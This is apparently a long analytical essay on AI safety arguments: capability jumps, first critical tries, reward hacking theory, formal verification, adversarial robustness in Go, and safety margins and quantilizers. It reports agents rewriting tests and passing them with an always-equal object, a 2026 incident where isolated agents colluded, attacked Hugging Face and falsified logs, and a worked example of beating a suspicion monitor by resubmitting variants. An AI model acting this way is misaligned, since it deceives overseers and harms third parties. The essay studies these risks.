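Smooth progress in capability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose four successive versions of the coding agent have a 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% chance of rewriting the tests without getting caught, while an honest repair always has a 60% chance of passing. An agent that always chooses the option more likely to succeed will make honest repairs in the first three versions, giving no warning that it will cheat every time in the fourth.

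Suppose a less calculating agent chose each option in proportion to its chance of success. The first version would try to cheat about one time in seven, and testers would notice long before it became good at cheating. So continuity helps most with systems that attempt bad options while they are still poor at them. Current agents often do this, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly enough to spoil the measurement of its abilities. A system that waited until it expected to succeed would be far more dangerous at the same level of capability.

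### New kinds of failure or new instances

If premise 3 is right, models at new levels of capability should fail in ways that earlier tests missed. The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack grew out of a joint effort to cheat the evaluation's automatic scorer, mostly by agents that had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to do honestly.

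Much of this fell into kinds of failure that researchers already knew about. ImpossibleBench had shown in 2025 that agents often cheat when no honest solution can pass. Researchers had also foreseen that models might break out of test environments. Shah and colleagues had recommended hardening these environments before models became able to escape with copies of themselves, and treating an AI system as an untrusted insider. They also had a category for harms that arise among several AI systems, but left it outside the scope of their paper. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, though it may have done so to keep its measurements clean, with little thought that the agents might conspire.

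The scale and organization of the attack surprised even specialists. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. She had imagined a few agents breaking out separately and assumed they wanted to steal answers. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to put great effort into falsifying the records of their actions. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case involved a single agent that edited its tests or read an answer file.

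The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own scores is the best candidate for a new kind of failure, because a designer who assumed each agent would maximize its own score would not have predicted it. But alignment researchers have long worried about cooperation among copies of an AI, and a new combination of known failures differs from a failure that no profession had imagined. This evidence suggests that people had foreseen these kinds of failure, but not this particular case or how far it would go.

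That supports the modest form of premise 3, because tests of earlier agents, which mostly worked alone, did not reveal what hundreds of stronger agents would do together. It is weaker support for the claim that capability gains bring failures that nobody could have imagined. Even a complete list of the kinds of failure would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI lacked a barrier that held.

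The cause of such incidents is also uncertain. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly, whether they can trace it to particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root cause. More thorough testing of earlier models could have revealed the tendencies before the next capability gain if those models already had them and lacked only the skill or opportunity to act on them, but not if the tendencies appeared without warning.

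### One try or many

Hugging Face survived, and investigators could study what had happened. Premise 4 concerns a failure that leaves nobody able to investigate. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties from June 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that people have to succeed on the "first critical try". He didn't claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, develops the point. It argues that before a certain moment, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After that moment it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers then have to rely on ideas they could test only on the weaker AI.

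Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is a long continuum, rather than a sharp line, between an AI that is powerless and one that can easily take over the world, since most technologies improve step by step. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through similar stages, able to resist control only in some circumstances, and people to observe and correct problems along the way. If people spent generations engineering smarter humans, they would likewise have many chances to notice trouble before the enhanced humans could defeat everyone else.

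Barnett and colleagues also point to the record. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, language models became much more controllable without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment. OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a related objection with a story about captive dragons, who roast their keepers once they are grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether the speed of a dragon's growth affects its safety, because there are no dragons. (They also charge that the whole position is untestable.)

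So far, iteration has worked on models that can't yet do irreversible harm. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter, S.K., replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model that tried would gain nothing. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it could win, especially if it can recognize a test. S.K. also doubts the comparison with enhanced humans, because they would keep most human instincts and would have to organize in large numbers to threaten anyone. Worry about later models is also compatible with good behaviour now. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned.

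Gradual progress in AI can also include a point of no return. Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, ties the "first critical try" to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A wrong guess about their aims would then be fatal for the first time. Barnett and colleagues are right that there will probably be many tries, but the earlier ones wouldn't make failing the last one any safer.

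The remaining disagreement is about how much people can learn from earlier tries. Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky goes from "you must succeed on the first critical try" to "you can't learn anything from experiments before it". Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, expects that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to correct them. In 2026 Yudkowsky restated his view in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). His defenders in the discussion below it say he never denied that people can learn from earlier tries, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. The essay uses the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. France had learned from that war, but when the line failed in 1940, the country fell and could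 not try again.

One of the other commenters there noted that the German plan also had a single chance and succeeded, so having one try doesn't make failure likely. Another argued that slow change helps only if somebody can see it, and cited the Mars Observer probe, where vapour built up for 11 months and no sensor detected the problem. A third said that at least two people had worked out before the Chernobyl disaster how that type of reactor could explode in exactly those circumstances. The manuals prohibited operators from approaching these conditions, but the control system didn't display the number they needed to follow that rule. If the third commenter is right, this irretrievable accident came from a failure that people had foreseen.

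One commenter split a one-shot problem into two parts: failure is likely to be fatal, and the attempt differs in important ways from all earlier attempts put together. This helps explain how premises 3 and 4 depend on each other. An irreversible attempt would be less alarming if it closely resembled a hundred successful ones, and the designers could repair the damage from a very different attempt and continue if it were reversible.

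The risk of an irreversible failure depends heavily on how much is learned from earlier stages. Suppose that AI passes through ten stages of capability, that each has a 30% chance of a new serious failure, and that half of such failures in the last three stages would be irreversible. The chance of at least one irreversible failure is then $1 - 0.85^3$, or about 39%. If lessons from the first seven stages cut the chance of a serious failure to 5% per stage, it falls to $1 - 0.975^3$, or about 7%. Iteration would have removed most of the risk, but the remaining 7% would still be intolerable if the failure meant extinction. These numbers are invented, but both sides need some estimate of how far the 30% will fall, and calling the problem "one try" or "a continuum" doesn't provide one.

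The July attack could be one of those lessons. It was severe enough to reveal weaknesses in OpenAI's precautions and mild enough to recover from, the sort of intermediate failure that Barnett and colleagues expect. Cotra is more pessimistic. She says that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating of six months earlier, though she offers no scale for this impression. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be capable of sustaining a hidden operation inside an AI company. The July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She isn't sure that there will be another warning this clear, because later agents may hide better and companies may cover up the problem. If so, several months without a known incident would be poor evidence that the lessons had worked.

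## What robustness against any loophole can cover

Suppose engineers prove that a coding agent can never edit the test files, whatever its task and whatever commands it tries. The proof rules out even attempts that nobody listed, as premise 5 requires. But in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 passed two contradictory tests by writing an object that counts as equal to any text. An agent could use that trick without touching the test files, so it could still cheat even though the proof is correct.

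Premise 5 is that only a design that does not depend on the list of failures covers failures the list omits. How much such a design covers depends on which loopholes its builders mean when they claim that it withstands "any" loophole.

### What "any" ranges over

The worst-case standard requires $B$, the set of loopholes within everything a system could do ($X$), to be empty. Nobody can write down $X$ or $B$ for a system that acts in the real world, so engineers work with two substitutes: $S$, the options they have described, and $B'$, their description of what counts as a loophole. They can then prove

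$$S \cap B' = \varnothing.$$

For this to establish that $B$ is empty, $S$ must include all of $X$ and $B'$ must include all of $B$. A loophole may lie outside $S$, for example if the engineers modelled the agent's own commands but forgot that it can start a second program that keeps running after the agent stops. A loophole may also lie inside $S$ but outside $B'$, like the object that equals everything. The proof covers the agent's changes to the program, but adding this object doesn't count as editing a test.

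Measurements on image classifiers show how much the choice of $S$ matters. Some classifiers come with a certificate, a proof that no change to the pixels below a stated size will alter the answer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that DensePure, then one of the best such methods, was provably correct on 77.8% of images at one limit. At a limit three times as large, where people still couldn't see the changes, the figure was 54.6%. The best ordinary classifier was right about 91% of unaltered images. A certificate for small pixel changes also doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or sticks a patch on it. Engineers can't simply combine defences, because making a classifier more resistant to one type of change can make it less resistant to another.

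### Objectives that cannot be gamed

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by choosing an objective that no behaviour can exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such an objective exists. They compare a proxy, the reward the agent receives, with the true reward, which represents what the designers want. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it ranks the wrong way round:

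$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen but is unhackable if the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. That leaves eight policies, and the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of any two.

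But suppose the robot can also decide at random whether to clean a room. Under this second proxy, always cleaning only the attic earns 1, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9, although it is worth 1.9 to the owner. The proxy was safe for the original eight policies but became hackable when random policies were added.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, which means roughly that the agent can start from some policy and make any sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates them all the same. This is because total reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each situation,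 so each reward function has a direction of steepest improvement. Unless the two directions coincide, some small adjustment within the set raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The theorem still holds if designers consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

If "any" covers all policies, designers can't meet the standard with a rough description of what they want. They would have to know how they rank every possible behaviour, which takes more foresight than listing loopholes.

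The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues found that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a condition to that result to exclude a degenerate case. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that no training process would encounter, so a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but the robot is very unlikely to find that policy.

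*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less demanding definition of hacking, due to Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the behaviour of an existing system. Hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. The paper proves that its repaired reward functions avoid this. The guarantee is useful to someone who already has a decent reference policy, but it ensures only that the new system will be no worse than that policy.

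### Approved actions

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimize a reward have to prevent reward hacking by restricting the set of policies or limiting optimization. One way to restrict the set is to let the system take only approved kinds of action. Arbital recommends this as an answer to the nearest unblocked strategy problem, because the approved list doesn't grow when the system becomes more capable, so designers no longer have to foresee new kinds of action.

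Designers who limit an AI to approved actions still have to know everything those actions can accomplish. Suppose a coding agent may only read a file, edit the program or run the tests. It could still pass the tests by writing an object that compares as equal to everything, because writing that object is an edit to the program. The designers could approve narrower categories, such as edits to the function named in the fault report, but these would also block some legitimate repairs.

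Actions can also be harmless separately and harmful together. With three approved actions, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 steps, before counting the different contents each edit could have. A better agent will find more of the useful sequences, good and bad, even if the list stays the same. An approved list therefore protects best when each action has few possible effects, as with a command that reports the time. Approving a command that runs arbitrary code is close to approving everything.

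### Stories of failure

Christiano's research method doesn't require a list of actions. He proposes a way of training an AI, then looks for a plausible story, even an exotic one, in which it produces a badly misaligned system or one that can't compete with ordinary AI. He fills in the story's details, and if they contradict each other, he drops it. If he is convinced that he could fill in the rest, he has to explain why no failure of that class can happen or come up with a different proposal.

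Under this method, a plan to reward the coding agent for passing tests would quickly fail, because someone could describe a trick that passes the tests without repairing the code. The researcher might then have a human review each repair. But someone could describe an agent that writes code too complicated for the reviewer to follow, and the new plan would fail too, even if no existing agent does this.

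The researcher doesn't need to know which story will come true, so the method relies much less on forecasts than ordinary planning does, but it relies completely on people's ability to think of stories. Christiano is looking for a proposal that nobody can think of a plausible way to break, and such a proposal may still have a flaw that nobody has thought of. The password program in Arbital's example would have passed this test until someone thought of timing its replies. Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a proposal that seems to work, and he expected a failed search to at least identify some simple cases where misalignment seems inevitable.

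A more recent plan from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, would depend less on anyone's imagination. One ARC researcher describes the aim as estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure from the structure a model acquires during training, without needing to see even one sample in which the model fails. The researchers would then train the model to reduce the estimate.

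This goal now concerns how probable a failure is rather than whether one exists, and estimating that probability requires a description of the inputs the model will receive. If the description leaves out an attacker who searches for unusual inputs, the estimate will too. Training the model to lower the estimate could also turn an error in the estimator into a new loophole.

### Proofs about a modelled world

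*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and may produce a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. The paper requires the world model to represent every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much.

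For the coding agent, the world model would describe the files, the test program and the programming language. "Never edits the tests" is easy to express formally, but "repairs the fault" is hard to specify because it depends on what the users wanted. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest using several specifications at once, or learning them, when no single one is adequate.

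They rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and at Level 3 human experts have audited the whole model. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is faithful to the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Level 5 comes closest to covering literally any loophole, but without a world model, engineers can specify and verify only how outputs relate to inputs, as with the program that answered "Yep" or "Nope". They can't verify that an output won't harm someone, because that depends on the world.

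Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose including a range of things a person might do and requiring the AI to be safe for each of them, so nobody has to predict which one the person will choose. But the range has to be wide enough to include what the person actually does. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter there asked how anyone would define a range that reliably contains every reaction to such a system.

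Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used an automatic tool to prove that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had no internal bugs. The proof did not cover the landing, or even the possibility of a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

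Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary models soon. He thinks scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict whether a new virus is harmful. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly compares the biology needed for such proofs to a thousand years of progress. Dickson adds that even with a perfect model, a buyer would have to confirm that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden back door or manufacturing defect.

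Some of this criticism targets a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that one proposal was for DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. That proof is much easier, but it depends on a list of pathogens, and premise 5 was supposed to avoid the need for a list. Martinez Suñe points out that the approach doesn't rely on a zero failure rate, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm.

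Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a proof that covers 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but 37% if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. However, such a model might exist only inside the AI, where nobody could audit it.

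Their best reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This answers people who prefer testing because it seems to require fewer assumptions. But stating the assumptions doesn't make them complete, and it leaves open how to choose a value for $\epsilon$.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a more exact account of how errors in the world model matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem on proxies: if the set of policies contains an open subset, any world model that ranks the policies differently from reality will put some pair in the wrong order, unless one of the two rates them all the same. This is true however accurate its predictions are. Designers can still limit the damage by planning less far ahead. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured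 as a difference in probability, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal the designers will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. No pair of policies is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides if the effective planning horizon is at most

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a largest error of 0.1%, the safe horizon is about 33 steps. Making the model 100 times as accurate extends the horizon only to about 317 steps. A long job for a coding agent may take hundreds of steps, so the model would have to be extremely accurate.

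Since $\delta$ is the largest error over all states and actions, engineers have to bound the error even in situations where they have no data. The formula also assumes that the model and reality have the same states. If the model has no variable for how long a program takes to reply, an attack that measures the delay doesn't count towards $\delta$.

### Defending a Go program

The board game Go removes most of these difficulties. The rules define every legal move and every win, so $X$ and $B$ are exact and nobody has to model the outside world. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2025) uses Go as an easy case for testing whether defences carry over to new attacks. It tests KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games with a "cyclic attack". In this attack, KataGo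 forms a ring of stones and does not respond when the whole ring is about to be captured, a mistake that amateurs easily learn to avoid.

Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the cyclic attack to its training games. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. A "visit" is one step of the program's search before it moves, and KataGo is superhuman with 64 visits.

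| Defence | Result against the original attack | Win rate of adversaries trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions (December 2023 version) | adversary never wins | 65% at 4,096 visits; 91% at 512 visits with another attack |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | program largely resists it | 42% at 65,536 visits; 81% at 512 visits with another attack |
| Vision transformer | adversary wins 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

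The adversary that won 91% of its games used 6% as much computation as the program it beat, and the one that won 81% used less than 5%. After KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks, another adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

Most of the successful attacks were again cyclic. People could see they were variants of the same trick, but the programs apparently learned each variant separately. In the terms used for the catalogs, training against listed instances did not cover other instances of the same kind. One attack was of a different kind, which nobody had trained KataGo against. The 91% adversary got the program to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing.

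Each defence made the attacks it was trained against mostly harmless. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The bottleneck was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training might speed this up. It disturbs a network's internal signals directly, so nobody has to construct a position that would cause the disturbance, though the trainer still has to decide which signals to disturb and by how much.

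Even in Go, Tseng and colleagues had to define robustness before they could test it. They asked whether the program makes losing blunders that a human would not, how much computation an attacker needs, and whether the program can overcome a weakness by searching longer. A program can meet any of these criteria while a winning attack still exists. The experiment therefore separates the difficulty of stating a worst-case standard from the difficulty of meeting it. Complete knowledge of the options and the goal made it possible to state the standard for Go, but the programs still came nowhere near meeting it.

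### What designers still have to foresee

Premise 5 is right that some designs cover failures nobody has listed. A certificate for small pixel changes covers every such change, including those no attacker has tried. A list of approved actions excludes actions the designers never imagined. In both cases, one assumption replaces a very long list of loopholes, which is worthwhile if checking the assumption is easier than completing the list. An engineer can test whether the coding agent's files contain any later commits, but it is much harder to check that the reviewers will recognize every dishonest repair.

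But the premise is wrong if it means that such a design covers everything the list omits. The design's assumptions could be false in ways nobody has thought of, and those are now the unknown unknowns. A single false assumption can allow all the loopholes the design was supposed to exclude. For instance, a proof that one isolated agent could not break out of OpenAI's July evaluation would not have covered 1,200 agents that had found a way to talk to each other.

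The worst-case standard is therefore more useful for judging the argument for a design than for certifying the design itself. It requires designers to state which options, failures and conditions their claim covers, and to treat everything else as unprotected. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people should be able to audit the world model or monitor it while the system runs, since its assumptions may hold only part of the time. For the coding agent, that could mean stopping the job as soon as a network connection appears, even if no one can explain how the agent might use it.

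## Safety margins and limited optimization

Suppose a rope breaks at 3,000 kg and its maker rates it for 1,000 kg. The spare strength covers wear, bad knots and misjudged loads, and the maker doesn't have to list them. If a bad knot halves the rope's strength and wear takes a fifth of what remains, it can still hold 1,200 kg, enough for a 1,150 kg load that the user thinks weighs 1,000 kg. It would also hold if a chemical nobody knew was harmful had caused the same loss of strength. But all these problems use up the same margin, so a further 10% loss would leave 1,080 kg of strength and the rope would break under that load.

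The designs in the previous section rule out unlisted failures as long as their assumptions are true. A safety margin leaves room for an assumption to be somewhat wrong.

### How engineers use margins

The philosopher of technology Sven Ove Hansson has written several studies of this practice. *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) defines a safety factor as the largest burden that engineers believe a system can bear undamaged, divided by the largest burden they allow. The rope's safety factor is roughly 3. Strictly speaking, a safety margin is a difference rather than a ratio, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft.

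In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They argue that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain these methods. Risk here means that the probabilities are known, while uncertainty means that they are unknown or imprecise, and sometimes that the possible outcomes are unknown too.

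*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five things that safety factors are meant to compensate for in standard accounts of structural mechanics: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theories of how a structure fails, possibly unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe the first two with probabilities, but they rarely have enough data about extreme cases. Two standard probability curves may fit a material's measured strength equally well but give very different estimates of how often a very weak piece occurs. The other three are even harder to describe with probabilities, because a calculation can't easily correct for the possibility that it is wrong. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson) concludes that engineers need both safety factors and probabilistic methods, and that probabilities are especially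 useful for setting priorities.

Safety factors give only limited protection against "unknown failure mechanisms", which seem to be the concern of the unknown-unknowns argument. Hansson notes that a safety factor typically protects against one particular mechanism, so a structure may need one factor for bending out of shape and another for fatigue. A safety factor covers an unknown cause only if that cause acts through the quantity that has the margin. For example, tripling the strength of a rope doesn't help if the hook opens.

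### What a margin needs

A margin therefore needs a measurable quantity, a known direction of danger, and a rough idea of how large surprises tend to be. A rope has all three, and so does the three-second gap drivers should leave behind the car in front, an example from *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*. The same paper describes toxicologists who divide a result from mice by a safety factor to estimate a reasonable exposure for people. They may not know how a chemical would harm a person, but they can measure the dose, and they usually expect a larger dose to be worse.

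Developers can easily apply a safety margin to the wrong quantity in an AI system. They might give a coding agent three times as many tests as they think it needs, but the agent can pass 1,000 tests as easily as ten by writing an object that compares equal to everything. The extra tests catch more honest mistakes but don't protect against this trick.

Three quantities look more promising for setting safety margins: how capable a model is at something dangerous, how hard a system searches, and how far its behaviour departs from behaviour that people already trust. Developers can measure each at least roughly, and beyond some point more of each means more danger. Estimating how large the surprises could be is harder, because nobody has the experience with generations of highly capable AI that rope makers have with worn ropes.

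### Precautionary thresholds

Some developers already put a margin on the first quantity by treating a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety policy at the time required stricter protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established whether the model had crossed this threshold. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it applied the protections. They guarded against theft of the model and attempts to get its help with such weapons.

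This safety margin covers several problems that nobody has to identify in advance. The testers may have prompted the model badly, a user may later find a better way to prompt it, or the tests may contain errors. Each of these would make the model more useful to a weapon maker than its scores implied, which is what the margin allows for. It does not cover dangers unrelated to weapons. For example, a margin on knowledge of biology would have made no difference to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

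The margin also depends on reliable measurement. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were so far apart that a developer who had set a limit at a third of the dangerous value could not have told whether the model was above or below it. Crossing a threshold early also helps only if the protections it triggers work.

### How a search uses up a margin

The main objection to safety margins for AI is that an agent searching for a high score may find and use up whatever margin its designers have left. Wear also weakens a rope, but the amount of strength lost doesn't depend on how much the rope has to spare. People use up margins too. Hansson mentions that drivers whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later.

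A safety margin large enough for a monitor's random errors can be too small when an agent selects among those errors. Suppose a monitor gives every patch a suspicion score. A patch that cheats should score 90, but the monitor makes random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The developers leave a generous margin and block everything above 30. A single cheating patch then gets through only if the monitor underrates it by at least 60 points, which happens about once in 740 times if the errors follow a normal distribution. An agent that can write 1,000 versions of the cheat and submit the one with the lowest score gets through about 74% of the time.

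The response is to build the safety margin into the search by limiting how many options the agent can try. If the agent can submit only ten versions, its chance of getting a cheat past the monitor is about 1.3%. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the aim as an AI that, when asked for one pink car, paints one car pink and then stops. Such an AI puts less pressure on every other part of its design, including parts with undiscovered flaws.

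Telling a system to settle for "good enough" does not limit how hard it optimizes. If any plan with at least a 95% chance of success is acceptable, then so is an extreme plan with a 99.999999% chance. The system could also satisfy the rule by building a second AI that searches as hard as it can. An effective limit has to exclude both kinds of plan.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a limit of this kind, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The designers choose a trusted distribution of actions, $\gamma$, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The system ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. Taylor called such a system a quantilizer. A quantilizing coding agent might consider the patches that competent programmers would write, rank them by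 their chance of passing the tests, and pick at random from the best 1%.

The limit on harm follows in two steps. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of $q$ under $\gamma$, so the system divides their probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of zero. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.) If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer chooses action $a$, then

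$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $h(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $h(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[h]}{q}.$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful or why, so it covers failures they haven't listed. It has the same form as the earlier bound on how far use may differ from testing, but here the designers set the factor $k$ themselves, at $1/q$. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

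If $q = 0.01$ and one action in a million in the trusted distribution causes a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe per action is at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000. This bound holds however many options the system examines. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple.

The bound weakens as the agent takes more actions. Over 100 actions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most 1%. Over 10,000 actions, the bound reaches 100% and no longer gives any assurance. An agent that takes 200 actions per job would reach that point after 50 jobs. Raising $q$ to 0.1 would delay it to 100,000 actions, but would make the agent's choices less selective.

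Even the per-action figure holds only if one in a million stays correct whatever the system has done before. Suppose a catastrophe requires three unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of one in 100 under $\gamma$. The trusted programmers would take all three about once in a million attempts. But if each action scores highest at its step, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ takes all three every time. This helps explain why ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI reports. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes the costs are independent.

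### Choosing what to trust

The bound depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. By the rule of three, supporting the one-in-a-million figure would take about three million trusted actions without a catastrophe, but people can gather that evidence before the system starts to search.

According to *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the guarantee also requires that the effects the score omits be harmful or neutral, or that any benefits among them be limited. If programmers do unlimited good that the score ignores, their average may look safe because this good offsets harms that the score also ignores. A quantilizer could select the harms and lose the benefits, so only plain imitation of the programmers has any guarantee in that case.

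Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing. In one, video pinball, a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey's true score penalized. On all three tasks, quantilizers did better than an agent trained only to maximize the stated score. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. On the third, controlling a hopping robot, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than imitation. The experiments show that quantilizing gives some protection against gaming the score, but they provide much less evidence that it is worth the extra effort when a developer could simply imitate people.

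In practice, nobody can write down how programmers behave, so developers would train a model to imitate them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is risky by studying a related limit, common in training language models, on how far an agent may depart from an original model. The departure is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the agent is than the original model to take the actions it takes. By this measure, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ departs by at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

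In one experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. The agent's total divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 units over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20, it used much of this allowance early to switch to silence, and the student then went silent too. Staying silent after that used almost none of the allowance, because the original model assigned a high probability to a silent conversation remaining silent. An automated judge preferred the original model to this agent in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the agent with a limit of 10 in 84.7%.

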